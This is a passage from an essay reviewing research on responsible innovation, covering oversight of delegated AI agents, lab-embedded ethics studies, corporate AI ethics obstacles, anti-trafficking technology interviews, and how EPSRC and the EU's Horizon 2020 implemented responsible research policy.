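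Many of the complaints were about the conditions users set for a task, such as what the agent could spend, which files it could open and when it had to ask permission. Ma and colleagues call the link between a value and such a condition "value-sensitive delegation", and they emphasize at what point the user can still change the condition. One user found that the agent was running up charges by checking 48 times a day whether anything was scheduled. Another had a simple rule that "nothing sends without a human", which took little effort because it was decided beforehand. A third was frustrated that the agent kept asking them to approve steps they had already requested.

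These accounts suggest separating three forms of oversight that designers often combine: gates, which set limits in advance; records, which let the user check the work afterwards; and requests, which interrupt the task to ask for a decision. Too many requests can numb users, as the Mozilla team saw with cookies, so a designer might use gates for serious actions and records for minor ones. Users also replaced the underlying model when they were dissatisfied, so the maker of an agent can't rely on one model's behaviour to protect a value, and the surrounding limits matter more.

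The study describes posts, not a representative sample of users, and one person may have written many of the posts. Human reviewers agreed with most of the language model's labels, but they checked only 400 posts and saw the model's labels before giving their own. More importantly, nearly all the evidence comes from direct stakeholders. Ma and colleagues left out courtesy, the thirteenth value on Friedman's list, because it concerns politeness between people rather than how users delegate. But an agent that sends messages also affects the people who receive them, and a lack of courtesy may be one of the first problems these indirect stakeholders face.

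### The four dimensions applied to AI

Some recent research uses anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness to analyse AI policy. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, sorted passages from 40 laws, court decisions and policy documents about copyright and AI training by these four dimensions and four other categories, such as transparency. Passages could belong to several categories, and they received 1,337 labels in total. Reflexivity was the rarest category, at 5.9% overall and 2.1% in the American documents.

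The study used the dimensions to categorize documents, without running scenario exercises or convening public panels. Its percentages depend heavily on the kind of document and don't measure how responsibly anyone behaved. British texts had the highest share of reflexivity, 9.2%, largely because they included a long government report weighing options, while a court has less occasion to question its own assumptions. One researcher did all the coding, and nobody else checked it.

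The method is still useful for finding gaps. None of the 40 documents creates a general duty to credit authors whose work developers use to train AI. Kochetkov then uses the categories to design six policy instruments, which is closer to the framework's original purpose. The documents also contain a clear case of responsiveness. The British government had proposed letting developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. After a consultation, it said it no longer preferred this option, though it did not choose another.

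In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) extend the tradition to scientists' own use of AI, but replace the four dimensions with disclosure, differentiation, narrative and proportionality. Their proposal grew out of a debate among researchers, mostly economists, on whether AI's benefits to science outweigh its risks and whether academics can manage those risks themselves. Participants who changed their minds during the debate accepted the benefits but doubted that academics could manage the risks themselves.

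Disclosure is the most developed of the four. Castellacci and colleagues cite findings that only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose the use of language models, and that readers rate work lower when they learn that AI helped. Honest authors are therefore penalised while everyone else benefits from their candour, so Castellacci and colleagues want disclosure to be mandatory, standardised and verifiable. This gives journals something definite to enforce, which the four dimensions do not. But a journal can enforce disclosure without asking why researchers are using AI or who gains from it, which the older framework asked first.

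## What happens in companies and engineering teams

Asking why a team is doing something, and who gains from it, helps only while the team can still change course. Few engineers are expected to ask these questions as part of their job. Erik Fisher, who studies the governance of science at Arizona State University, tried adding a person who is. In his approach, socio-technical integration research (STIR), a social scientist or philosopher joins a laboratory, usually for twelve weeks, and discusses decisions with the researchers as they make them.

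### A social scientist in the laboratory

STIR works in what Fisher calls the "midstream" of research, after a funder has approved a project and before regulators see a product. The visitor uses a protocol that divides each decision into four parts. Schuurbiers (2011), in *What happens in the Lab*, describes a conversation with a doctoral student in Delft who was choosing a gene to insert into a microbe. It fits the protocol's headings like this:

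| Part of the decision | Question | The student's case |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | What is there to decide? | Which gene from another species to insert |
| Considerations | What bears on the choice? | Technical fit, available materials and novelty, and also unease about putting "a piece of human" into a microbe |
| Alternatives | What else is possible? | A human gene, a mouse gene, or a synthetic copy of the human sequence |
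| Outcome | What follows? | The student used the mouse gene |

The student had discussed the technical considerations with supervisors, but not the unease. The protocol didn't change the decision, which the student had already made, but it brought out a moral reason that had affected the work without anyone discussing it. The conversation then moved on to public concerns about genetic modification.

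Schuurbiers did this with four doctoral students in Delft and in Tempe, Arizona, spending 8 to 12 hours a week in each laboratory. The clearest change in behaviour came from a remark at a group meeting. Schuurbiers had noticed that people wore two layers of plastic gloves to protect themselves from acrylamide, a toxic chemical, and then opened cupboards without taking off the outer layer. The debate moved on to lab coats, which hardly anyone wore. A few days later, several members of the group were wearing them again.

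Other conversations reached the second-order reflexivity that Stilgoe and colleagues wanted. The students were sure that research benefits society, but much less sure that their own would. They also thought that demands for useful results would hold science back, although private organisations funded most of their projects and expected practical applications. When Schuurbiers asked how they would divide a limited budget, they saw that someone has to judge usefulness in advance. These conversations led to no observable change in the research, and Schuurbiers valued them for the reflection itself.

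Fisher's project report to the US National Science Foundation covers 30 such studies in 13 countries. According to the copy on Grantome, a database of research grants, laboratory researchers came to see their work differently in 93% of the studies, deliberated more about values in 83%, and adjusted their procedures or research directions in 66%. The visitors could decide how much to use the protocol. All eleven who used it frequently recorded adjustments, as did about nine of the eleven who used it infrequently, judging by the report's percentages. None of the eight who worked without it recorded any.

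The pattern is striking, but nobody assigned the protocol at random. Regular meetings and changes are both easier in a welcoming laboratory, so some of the difference may come from the laboratories rather than the protocol. The visitors also reported their own results. The figures are good evidence that structured questioning can lead to changes in a working laboratory, but weaker evidence of how often it would elsewhere.

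The recorded changes vary a lot in importance. Fisher and Guston (2012), in *STIR*, describe an engineer studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. The engineer had found none after the wash cycle, but got much more informative results after switching to the drying cycle, an idea raised in a protocol discussion. A genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients. In an environmental engineering laboratory, a researcher first dismissed a conversation about disposing of nanomaterials as "a waste of time", but soon stopped throwing them out with municipal waste, then called a meeting to decide whether they were hazardous waste. The group couldn't settle the question. The researcher came to think such talks worthwhile partly because they reveal gaps in policy that nobody sees from outside.

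Many of these changes made the research better or safer by standards the researchers already accepted, and the method's success may depend on this. Schuurbiers found that students were willing to discuss wider issues because the conversations also helped with their experiments. A year and a half after one visit, the laboratory's director said that some changes had lasted, but only those connected to a student's own research motivations. The visitor has no authority to insist on anything and must stay on good terms with the hosts. STIR is therefore better suited to raising concerns that researchers have overlooked than concerns they would reject.

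### The same method in a company

Most research and development in Europe and the United States takes place in industry, where people may have less patience with a visiting researcher. Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012), in *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry*, tried the method at DSM, a Dutch health, nutrition and materials company with more than 22,000 employees. Flipse held ten weekly discussions with each of five researchers who were developing a renewable substitute for a petrochemical product, and interviewed them before and after. The team added an economic perspective to the protocol's technical and social ones, because a company's decisions are hard to understand without it.

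At first, most of the five saw the meetings as something extra. By the end, all of them thought considering social and ethical aspects could be part of their work, though one doubted this would be true for everybody. One changed how they communicated with management, and another organised a meeting on communication. The managers agreed that the visits had helped the individuals, but had hoped for a more obvious benefit to the company.

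Flipse and colleagues concluded that corporate boundaries do not prevent this kind of reflection, but their results suggest a narrower conclusion. The social concerns the researchers took up, such as sustainability, fitted the company's image, so the study doesn't show what happens when a concern would cost the company money or embarrass it. The study also ended after twelve meetings, and Flipse and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may have given answers they thought the visitor wanted or may have returned to old habits. The researchers suggest linking social aspects to the performance indicators that companies already use for innovation projects. This would give managers a reason to continue, but it might also filter out any concern that doesn't improve the indicators.

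### Values levers

Katie Shilton, a researcher in information studies, looked for activities that get engineers to talk about values without a protocol. From 2007 to 2010, Shilton worked at the Center for Embedded Networked Sensing in Los Angeles with about twenty computer scientists and statisticians who were building phone software that recorded people's locations and habits. Shilton studied the group and also argued for values such as privacy, consent and the deletion of old data.

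Shilton's *Finding Values Levers* defines values levers as practices that open new conversations about social values and help a team agree to treat those values as design criteria. *Building Values into the Design of Pervasive Mobile Technologies* (Shilton, 2011) lists several, including testing a product internally, working with people from other disciplines, designing around constraints, asking users for feedback, dealing with institutional rules, applying for funding, and having support from leaders and a values advocate. For example, an engineer who tests a location tracker by carrying it for a week will see their home and daily routine on the map, and so has a personal reason to ask who else can see them.

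Some of these levers are already part of design work, while others have to be introduced. The existing ones are attractive because a team will test its software and apply for funding whether or not an ethicist is present. A manager who wants more discussion of values could therefore start by having the developers use the product themselves, which takes almost no extra effort.

Practices that prompt a team to discuss values can also mislead it. Shilton and Anderson's *Blended, not Bossy* describes focus groups in which the Los Angeles team showed cyclists a prototype for planning and recording their routes. Very few of the cyclists worried about privacy, and some developers took this as evidence that users did not care about it. But the prototype showed only the interface, with no sign that the system would store each rider's home, workplace and daily route, or that somebody could steal or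 sell this information. The developers had asked for feedback without giving people the information they needed to judge the product, much as early browsers asked for consent to cookies without saying what the cookies were for.

Shilton and Anderson think a values advocate can help prevent such mistakes by translating between ethical ideas and technical choices, and by spotting conflicts the team has not noticed. An advocate's job also rewards thinking about values, which an engineer's job usually does not. But they call the role expensive and privileged, and warn that advocates may narrow the discussion to the values they already know. Their evidence comes from grant-funded university projects, where finishing a product on time matters less than in most companies.

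### Deadlines, authority and incentives

Between about 2020 and 2024, several research groups interviewed people trying to make AI more responsible from inside companies. AI development has changed a great deal since then, so these studies are now mainly a record of the obstacles people faced at the time. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) provides a more recent check, based on interviews with 14 people working on AI against human trafficking, only some of them in companies.

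In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues studied technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into products. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. A concern raised just before a launch can delay it, and afterwards the team moves on to the next product. Ali and colleagues called the result decoupling, in which a company adopts a policy but its products and daily practices change little.

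The newer interviews also support the point about time. A researcher who developed a screening tool for workers at risk of exploitation said the team could visit users because it had the "luxury of time" in a research institute. Another, who was building a prototype to assess the risk of forced labour at sea, wanted to spend time with the people who would use it, but the fellowship that paid for the work provided neither the resources nor the connections. The researcher lost motivation and left the prototype unfinished. A lack of time can therefore stop this work in a university as well as in a company.

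Ethics work is harder when the people doing it have little authority. Ali and colleagues found that people who raised ethical issues took on personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds, and that frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they depended on. Michael Madaio and colleagues (2020) designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners and concluded that its main use might be organisational, turning improvised efforts into a regular process and giving individual advocates something to cite.

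An official mandate is stronger than a checklist. One of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviewees, for example, works in a research unit of an international organisation, handles data on people who have received help after being trafficked, and doesn't share case information with the police. The unit belongs to the part of the organisation responsible for protection, so refusing police requests is part of its job. An engineer who refused the same request in a company would probably have to justify it personally.

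Reflection exercises do little to change who has authority. In 2024, David Gray Widder and colleagues reported on three corporate teams and one activist team that played a game about AI ethics. They found that power within a team affected who was willing to criticise, and that the game was unlikely to change products directly, though it might help critics find allies. These findings are a reason for caution about a newer proposal by Reis (2026), in *Design Concept*, for an AI-run interactive story that would give each technology worker one of about ten "archetypes" to discuss with colleagues in a workshop of up to an hour. Reis assumes that these workers have little time for reflection and may be penalised socially for raising ethical issues. Both assumptions are plausible, but a workshop would not remove either obstacle, and nobody has yet tested the design.

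Incentives affect which concerns count. The workers Ali and colleagues studied found it hard to express ethics in the metrics that determined success in their companies. In 2026, an interviewee who leads work on supply-chain software for companies said that most customers don't care about forced labour and look for it because of investors, and that "we still need to drive revenue first". Another 2026 interviewee, who advises charities, saw a similar problem there, because "the customer of a non-profit project is the donor", not the person it is meant to help. Removing the profit motive therefore does not automatically make an organisation answer to the people its technology affects.

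### Responsibility passed along, and information kept back

Modern software combines parts from many suppliers, and each supplier can think that ethics is someone else's job. In 2023, Widder and Dawn Nafus published interviews with 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities. The engineers often felt that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were outside their responsibility or their power to address. Someone who makes a general face-detection component does not know who will use it, while the customer who does know may be unable to change how it works.

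The same thing happens in anti-trafficking work. A software engineer told Do-Ngoc and Carmel that ethics is a matter for whoever applies a technology, because its maker cannot know how people will use it. A developer of investigative tools said that after several rounds of validation, the final decision was "up to the courts". A maker can't foresee everything, and a court should have the last word on guilt. But a judge sees only the cases that reach court, and police may have gone to the homes of people the software wrongly flagged long before then. The maker also decides which data the software uses and which patterns it treats as suspicious, and others can't easily undo those choices later.

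Commercial secrecy conflicts most directly with responsible innovation. Vincent Blok and Pieter Lemmens argued in 2015 that the framework assumes more openness than companies can allow. Firms often profit from innovation because they know something their competitors don't. If a firm tells stakeholders everything they need to influence a product early, it may give away the advantage that made the product worth developing. Blok and Lemmens therefore considered it naive to expect mutual responsiveness between innovators and society in commercial innovation.

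The DSM study allows a small test of their argument. Flipse and colleagues signed a confidentiality agreement covering the technical details and the participants' identities, and the published account does not fully describe the project. The company's researchers could still reflect with an outsider who had promised discretion, but nobody else could judge whether they had overlooked something. Secrecy therefore conflicts more with inclusion than with reflexivity. A company can include others and still protect its secrets by consulting people about the problem before it has a solution to protect, or by sharing details with a few representatives under a confidentiality agreement. But representatives are much less useful if they cannot report back to the people they speak for.

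### Fourteen people trying to help

Do-Ngoc and Carmel chose the anti-trafficking field because profit does not explain neglected principles there as readily as it does in commercial firms. People who build technology against trafficking generally share a commitment to fighting exploitation, yet they disagree about what responsible work requires and often fail to act on their own concerns.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people for 30 to 90 minutes each between October 2025 and February 2026. The interviewees included researchers, software developers, charity staff and a person with police experience. They had worked on projects such as a support chatbot, tools for searching the dark web, and risk scores for suppliers. Do-Ngoc and Carmel traced the interviewees' ethical concerns through four moments: perceiving a concern, judging its importance, acting on it, and building the result into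 a system that lasts.

Some concerns went unnoticed. The interviewee with police experience looked for trafficking by linking visa categories, travel histories, addresses and financial records. Asked whether indicators such as nationality could lead to racial profiling, this person neither rejected the concern nor defended the practice, replying, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry." By contrast, an academic who builds tools for police and border agencies worried about biased training data and the blurred line between trafficking, smuggling and illegal immigration. Working with police therefore doesn't by itself determine which concerns people notice.

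When people did see the same issue, they weighed it differently. The charity behind the chatbot saw data that could identify a user as a danger, because an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. The developer of investigative tools saw such data as a way to find victims, and took privacy to mean little more than protecting the data the developer already held. The academic working with police accepted that linking personal records could help, but thought identifying individuals created a completely different level of risk, and that human rights justified the loss of investigative power.

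Deciding that something mattered was often not enough to put it into practice or keep it going. A researcher who analysed companies' statements about modern slavery wished that the project had found better ways to involve survivors. The academic who worked on the police tools proposed a way of assessing vulnerability that didn't simply put women and children first, because that rule prevents men from ever ranking as highly vulnerable, but few people adopted the method. A developer who had worked for charities described tools that stopped running when the staff responsible for them left.

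Some commitments reached the product. The chatbot has no user accounts, does not collect IP addresses, resets after two hours without activity and has a button for leaving quickly. The team that made the screening tool for workers considered adding photographs to help tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff were in favour, but the team decided the risk of harm was too great and left the photographs out. Other concerns narrowed during development. The developer of investigative tools checked for bias and audited where data came from, which makes results more reliable but doesn't address whether anyone should collect the data.

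Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed people about their work but did not observe it, and a thoughtful interviewee may still build a harmful system. They found most of the participants through professional contacts and referrals, and they did not interview survivors or workers. Interviews with fourteen people in such different jobs can show the range of problems, but not how common each one is.

### Is the "gap" the wrong picture?

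Governments, companies and universities have proposed more than 160 sets of ethical principles for AI, according to *Responsible AI* (2026). Researchers usually call the difficulty of applying them a gap between principles and practice. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) gives five explanations for this gap, including a divide between disciplines and an excess of tools. It recommends a flexible impact assessment that teams repeat as a project develops and that includes the people affected.

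Do-Ngoc and Carmel object that this picture treats principles as finished before the work begins, so that teams only have to carry them out. In their view, people work out what a principle means while dealing with particular data and users, an idea they share with Lorenn Ruster and Jenny Davis (*The Gaps that Never Were*, 2025). For example, no general principle of privacy implies that a screening tool should leave out the photographs. The team had to weigh a real benefit against a possible harm, and in doing so decided what protecting workers meant in that tool. Van de Poel's account of specifying a value describes much the same kind of judgement.

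The objection is less convincing for other cases. The researcher with the forced-labour prototype knew what responsible development required but lacked the means to do it, which is a gap in the ordinary sense. The unfulfilled wish to involve survivors is another such gap. Do-Ngoc and Carmel themselves describe concerns as "lost or weakened", and a concern can be lost only if, by some standard, it should have been kept. Their evidence fits their more modest claim that there is no single gap.

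If the stronger claim were true and principles simply changed through practice, the investigative developer's narrow idea of privacy might count as a legitimate interpretation. People outside the project need a fixed standard to judge it too narrow. Manders-Huits's objection applies here too, because observing how people interpret a value cannot show that they interpret it well. A team can accept that principles need interpretation and still treat some interpretations as mistakes.

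*Responsible AI* argues that the relation between value and responsibility is a paradox that organisations have to keep managing, and that they wrongly treat it as a trade-off they can optimise. This helps explain why a single ethics review before launch often disappoints. The argument is less useful to someone who has to decide this week whether to collect photographs, because the decision still has to favour one side.

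### What each explanation would have a company do

The competing explanations imply different remedies. If engineers lack ethical skill, a company should train them. If they lack power, it should give ethics staff authority, time and protection. If their institutions make some concerns hard to see, it should set up lasting ways to bring in other people's knowledge. For each remedy, the interviews include at least one case that supports it and one that it would miss.

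| Explanation | Remedy | A case it fits | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | Training, practice in ethical reasoning | A developer who recalled not knowing enough about data protection while working for charities | The researcher who knew that the prototype needed its users' involvement but had no resources |
| Lack of power | Mandates, budgets, protection for critics | The same researcher, and the unit whose mandate lets it refuse to share data | The investigator who did not see profiling as an issue, and might use more authority to link more records |
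| Institutional setting | Continuing work with affected people, shared review of problems and data | The same investigator, who might have learned about profiling from the people it affects | The supply-chain software lead, who sees the problem but needs revenue |

STIR gives some support to the skill explanation, because researchers often changed what they did after someone asked good questions. But those researchers were free to change their own experiments. Much of the company evidence concerns people who already understood the issue, so more training would probably have informed them better without making them more able to act. The institutional explanation accounts for more of the 2026 interviews than the other two do, but it is the hardest to turn into a plan, and the 14 interviews do not test whether the proposed remedy works.

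A company needs to find out where employees' concerns stop getting attention. It could take five concerns raised in the past year and trace what happened to each. If nobody raised any, bringing in outsiders may be more useful than appointing an ethics officer. If managers overruled concerns without giving reasons, they should start by writing the reasons down. If everyone agreed with a concern but nobody acted on it, someone probably needs a budget or the authority to delay a release.

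Do-Ngoc and Carmel also recommend that teams document the alternatives they rejected, including data they deliberately did not collect. An ordinary review of the finished screening tool would not reveal that photographs had been left out, and a new developer might add them as an obvious improvement. The Value Register in IEEE 7000 would be a natural place for such a record. The tool has since moved to another institution and its team has adapted it for use in more countries, so the people who now maintain it need to know why it has no photographs.

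## What happened when research funders adopted responsible innovation

An ethics adviser inside a company can usually only ask colleagues to think about who gains from a product. A public research funder can make that thinking a condition of its grants, which most university scientists need. Two large funders adopted responsible innovation as policy in the 2010s: the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the UK's largest public funder in those subjects, and the European Commission, through Horizon 2020, a research programme worth nearly €80 billion.

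### EPSRC's policy

EPSRC began in 2009 with one call for nanoscience proposals that required applicants to consider the social, health and environmental risks of their work. Over the next four years, a few staff members and outside academics persuaded the council to go much further. The SPICE balloon test helped their case because it gave everyone from portfolio managers to executives a real decision to try the framework on.

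In autumn 2013, EPSRC published a policy based on the framework by Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, renaming the four dimensions "anticipate, reflect, engage, act" (AREA). EPSRC still uses this version, in which it explicitly asks researchers to reflect on the purposes of their work and their motivations for doing it.

EPSRC also expects universities to help researchers develop these skills, but it "does not wish to be prescriptive" about how, and accepts that detailed consideration may sometimes be premature or unwarranted. This flexibility is sensible for a council that funds both pure mathematics and synthetic biology, but it meant that in most cases no specific action was required.

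### What applicants did

In *Organisational institutionalisation of responsible innovation* (2020), Owen, Pansera and colleagues examined EPSRC and the universities it funded from 2008 to 2018. They interviewed 11 EPSRC staff and 13 academics, searched calls and proposals for the policy's key terms, and analysed reports from EPSRC's doctoral training centres.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| 299 calls for proposals, 2013–2017 | 19% mentioned responsible innovation, rising from 5% in 2013 to about a third from 2015 |
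| The 58 calls that mentioned it | 59% only pointed applicants to the framework, 18% asked them to build activities into the project, and two calls linked it to the assessment of proposals |
| All proposals, 2009–2017 | Fewer than 1.5% mentioned it in any year |
| Proposals on topics the researchers chose themselves, 2009–2017 | Eight mentioned it, and EPSRC funded two of them |
| 115 doctoral training centres, 2016 | 60% reported specific ethics training, but only 3.5% reported training that followed the framework |

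EPSRC's responsible innovation policy became weaker as it spread to more of the council's funding calls. The few calls that mentioned responsible innovation in 2013 and 2014 tended to set firm requirements. In 2015 EPSRC added a short paragraph about it to its template for calls, and after that most mentions were just this paragraph.

Researchers responded mainly where EPSRC asked for something specific. By value, 81% of the funded projects that mentioned responsible innovation were in quantum technology, the doctoral centres and synthetic biology, where the calls for proposals included substantial text on the subject. In the doctoral centres, encouragement without a requirement achieved little. EPSRC's 2013 call encouraged applicants to include responsible innovation in their training but did not make it an assessment criterion. Three years later, only about four of the 115 centres reported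 training that followed the framework.

These figures measure the policy's reach better than how responsibly people behaved. A chemist who changed a project after talking to local residents but never used the official terms would not be counted. The doctoral centres had only 100 words to answer a question about ethics in general. Still, Owen and Macnaghten had helped write the framework, so they had good reason to hope for better results, which makes their unflattering findings more credible.

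### Competing ideas of responsibility

Some academics thought that responsible innovation threatened their independence. One interviewee said that physics succeeds because it deals only in "facts of nature". Others said that their research was far from any application, or assumed that it benefited society. Doctoral students and early-career researchers were often more open to the idea, but had the most to lose by spending time on something that did not count towards promotion.

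Owen and colleagues explain this resistance through three sets of norms that already compete within universities: independent scholarship, economic usefulness and meeting managers' targets. Each defines a responsible academic differently. A chemist could publish honestly, license a discovery to a company and meet every target without asking whether people want the product. EPSRC's policy added a duty without removing any of the old ones. Meanwhile, the government mainly wanted research to increase growth and productivity.

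One result was decoupling, in which universities accepted the policy but carried on much as before. Some academics treated responsible innovation as another name for research integrity, laboratory safety or public outreach. One interviewee described the attitude as "we'll get a social scientist involved to take care of it". Decoupling was easy because EPSRC's reviewers concentrated on scientific quality. An EPSRC employee said the council was unlikely to ask a social scientist to review responsible innovation when it was such a small part of an application.

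Support inside EPSRC was also less secure than its policy suggested. The council disbanded the advisory group that had promoted responsible innovation, and its main plan for 2016–2019 mentioned the subject only once, briefly. Interviewees described initiatives that collapsed when a senior supporter left.

Research councils had earlier persuaded academics to take the economic and social impact of their work seriously, but this took about a decade of funding, incentives, formal expectations and sanctions. Owen and colleagues therefore recommended that the national assessment of university research also consider responsible innovation and the difference it makes. Because the assessment affects universities' funding, this would give them a strong reason to act. But interviewees complained that nobody seriously examined the claims about impact in grant applications, so a new requirement could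 produce little more than well-written paragraphs unless someone checked them.

EPSRC received the findings in April 2018 and tightened its requirements. In its next call for doctoral centres, also in 2018, it required every student to receive training in the framework and every centre to show that it had committed resources. It funded 75 centres in 2019. Mandatory training reaches many more people but does not necessarily change their research. *The EPSRC's responsible innovation framework*, which describes a pilot project, notes that little empirical work had investigated whether such training alters design practices.

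### How the EU arrived at six "keys"

The European Commission made responsible research and innovation (RRI) a "cross-cutting issue" that every part of its Horizon 2020 programme, which ran from 2014 to 2020, was supposed to consider. It also funded a dedicated RRI programme, Science with and for Society, which received €462 million, or about 0.6% of Horizon 2020's budget.

Von Schomberg's 2011 definition had described innovators and society responding to one another. Commission officials divided RRI into six themes, which they called keys. The table lists the aim of each, based on *A new Horizon for Society* by Meier and Byland (2020) of SwissCore, a Swiss liaison office for research in Brussels. The last column gives invented examples of how a project could appear to satisfy a key without achieving much.

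| Key | Aim | How a project could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Public engagement | Researchers and the public shape research together | It gives a public lecture after making every decision |
| Gender equality | Balanced teams, and attention to gender in the research itself | It has a balanced team that tests a drug mostly on men |
| Science education | Citizens understand science and can contribute to it | It visits a school once |
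| Open access | Anyone can read the results, early and free of charge | It publishes free papers that only specialists can follow |
| Ethics | Research is honest, lawful and acceptable to society | It completes the consent forms for a study that serves nobody |
| Governance | Institutions become more inclusive and accountable | It sets up a committee that nobody consults |

The Commission chose the keys more for administrative reasons than theoretical ones. In *An unfinished journey* (2021), Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten explain that the keys came from existing lines of work in the Commission's earlier science and society programme, and that keeping them gave staff continuity. In 2013 the Commission considered four options, from business as usual to binding law, and adopted the one called "improved business as usual". Some later versions of the keys left out governance because officials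 found it too hard to implement.

Researchers could understand the six keys and officials could measure them. The keys also covered gender inequality in science, a real problem that the 2013 framework hardly mentioned. But none of them corresponds to anticipation or second-order reflexivity, so a project could do well on all six without anyone asking why it existed or what might happen if it succeeded. Horizon 2020 therefore tested whether the EU could turn its own policy into routine practice, and only partly tested the four-dimension framework.

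### Where RRI got lost

Novitzky, Bernstein and colleagues (2020), in *Improve alignment of research policy and societal values*, looked for the keys at each stage of Horizon 2020. They read policy documents, calls and evaluation material for 19 parts of the programme, and interviewed 257 people involved in them. They also used software to search the stated objectives of 13,644 projects for 10 to 12 keywords per key.

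Responsible research and innovation (RRI) was prominent in the general strategy, less so in the calls, and largely absent from the criteria for judging proposals. Applicants could therefore be told that RRI was a priority but get no credit for addressing it. Novitzky and colleagues found that people who referred to RRI often misunderstood it or used it as an "empty signifier", a term with no definite content.

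Novitzky and colleagues cite a survey of more than 3,100 researchers with Horizon 2020 grants, the vast majority of whom were not familiar with the concept of responsible innovation. The policy had therefore not reached most of the people whose work it was supposed to change. Novitzky and colleagues point out that being unfamiliar with the concept doesn't make the researchers irresponsible, since people can consider ethics without knowing the EU's name for it.

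The keyword search has a similar limitation to the one at EPSRC, because a project's summary may leave out work that the project does. Horizon 2020 was also still running at the time. But the documents, interviews and project descriptions all support the same conclusion, and the finding that evaluation criteria were missing doesn't depend on anyone's choice of words.

### Why the programme's parts differed

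*Challenges in the implementation of responsible research and innovation across Horizon 2020* (Tabarés, Loeber and colleagues, 2022) gives a more detailed explanation, based on 112 interviews about eight parts of the programme. It came from the same EU-funded project as the earlier study, so it helps explain that study's result but does not independently confirm it.

| Part of Horizon 2020 | How far RRI got | What the researchers found |
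|---|---|---|
| European Research Council (basic research) | No significant presence | Many interviewees thought RRI would dilute the council's only criterion, scientific excellence |
| Industrial technologies | Some aspects in projects | Economic aims dominated, and some people feared that openness would help competitors |
| Security | Programme texts and some calls and projects | "Citizens" turned out to mean practitioners, public authorities and industry |
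| Nuclear research | No significant presence | Public engagement mostly meant telling people about results |
| Food and agriculture | Every level, including evaluation criteria | Projects often worked with farmers, companies and other groups |

Some of the obstacles were practical. Many of the national advisers who help researchers apply for EU money had not heard of RRI, and the programmes offered applicants little guidance. Other obstacles concerned beliefs about science. An interviewee who tried to introduce RRI to a food project said that colleagues took offence, as though it implied that their earlier work had been irresponsible. The name may have contributed, since it can sound like an accusation.

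The lack of a clear mandate was a further obstacle, and commercial and security interests in secrecy made it worse. One interviewee from the European Research Council's part of the programme regarded RRI as a waste of space that applicants could otherwise use to demonstrate excellence. This was reasonable under the rules, because the council scored only excellence. In the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, which support researchers' training and mobility, the Commission told evaluators not to consider ethical issues, which a separate board reviewed. Applicants tended to see ethics as a table to fill in.

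Food research is the most encouraging case, but the policy deserves only modest credit for it. Tabarés and colleagues attribute much of the success to an existing emphasis on involving many kinds of people. RRI may have done best there because it promoted an aim the programme already had.

### What the EU's indicators measured

The Commission used two main indicators to track RRI. The first was the percentage of projects in which citizens, civil society organisations or "other societal actors" helped to shape the research. Officials flagged these projects while preparing the grants. Meier and Byland report that by January 2020 they had flagged 11% of projects overall, about 80% in the Science with and for Society programme, and 0.3% at the European Research Council.

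A flag recorded what a project planned to do, and the Commission had no adequate system for checking what happened later. It also didn't record why an official had flagged the project. If one team consulted patients and redesigned a medical sensor as a result, while another consulted them and ignored what they said, both would count equally. A third team that noticed a serious problem by itself and dropped a line of research because of it would not count.

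The second indicator was the number of lasting changes, such as setting up an ethics committee, that research institutions made with money from Science with and for Society. The target was 100, and by February 2020 officials had recorded about 400. The total still included one-off activities that would end with the funding, so Meier and Byland expected the final number to be lower. Even a committee that lasts might meet only once a year and never change a project.

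In 2015, an expert group chaired by Roger Strand tried to develop better indicators. It defined the keys more broadly and added social justice and sustainability. According to Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten, the performance indicators nevertheless became tied to the keys, which strengthened the impression that RRI consisted only of them. Officials could count open publications and women on research teams much more easily than they could assess the purpose of research, so these measures came to define RRI.

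### Was the idea at fault, or its implementation?

Novitzky and colleagues defend the effort, calling the progress "nontrivial" given how long scientists and engineers had largely set research policy themselves. They also argue that when such a policy fails, critics tend to wrongly blame its goal instead of the way officials carried it out.

Open access gives this defence some support. Horizon 2020 grant contracts required scientific publications to be free to read, and Tabarés and colleagues found high awareness of open access even at the European Research Council, whose programme documents never used the term RRI. Similarly, at EPSRC, responsible innovation appeared mainly in the areas where the council had asked for it. Horizon 2020 projects also usually lasted three to five years, and Tabarés and colleagues think that institutions need much longer to change their habits.

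But open access is unusually easy to enforce, because checking whether a paper is free to read is much easier than checking whether a team has honestly examined its motives. If a funder turns reflection into something it can score, it may end up with another set of keys. Novitzky and colleagues list the unclear concept among the causes of the trouble, so the idea itself is partly to blame. The funders' other aims also got in the way. The framework encourages people to question whether growth or scientific excellence should come first, but the funders had already decided that they should.

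Supporters also point to the community of researchers that formed around the subject. The *Journal of Responsible Innovation* published just over 300 articles in its first ten years, according to its editors' review, *Responsible innovation scholarship* by Fisher, Smolka and colleagues (2024). This is an achievement, but it is much stronger evidence of research about responsible innovation than of change in the laboratories it was meant to influence.

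Both cases are good evidence that general guidance does not make responsible innovation routine. They provide much less evidence about what a funder could achieve by requiring responsible innovation, scoring it, paying for it and following it up, because neither funder tried this across its whole programme.

### The EU after Horizon 2020

The next programme, Horizon Europe, runs from 2021 to 2027. The Commission ended Science with and for Society as a separate programme and merged what remained with its support for countries that win fewer research grants. According to Meier and Byland, the Commission reasoned that the old programme had already spurred institutional change, so continuing it would not be effective. Tabarés and colleagues found the decision troubling because most of the people they interviewed still knew little about RRI.

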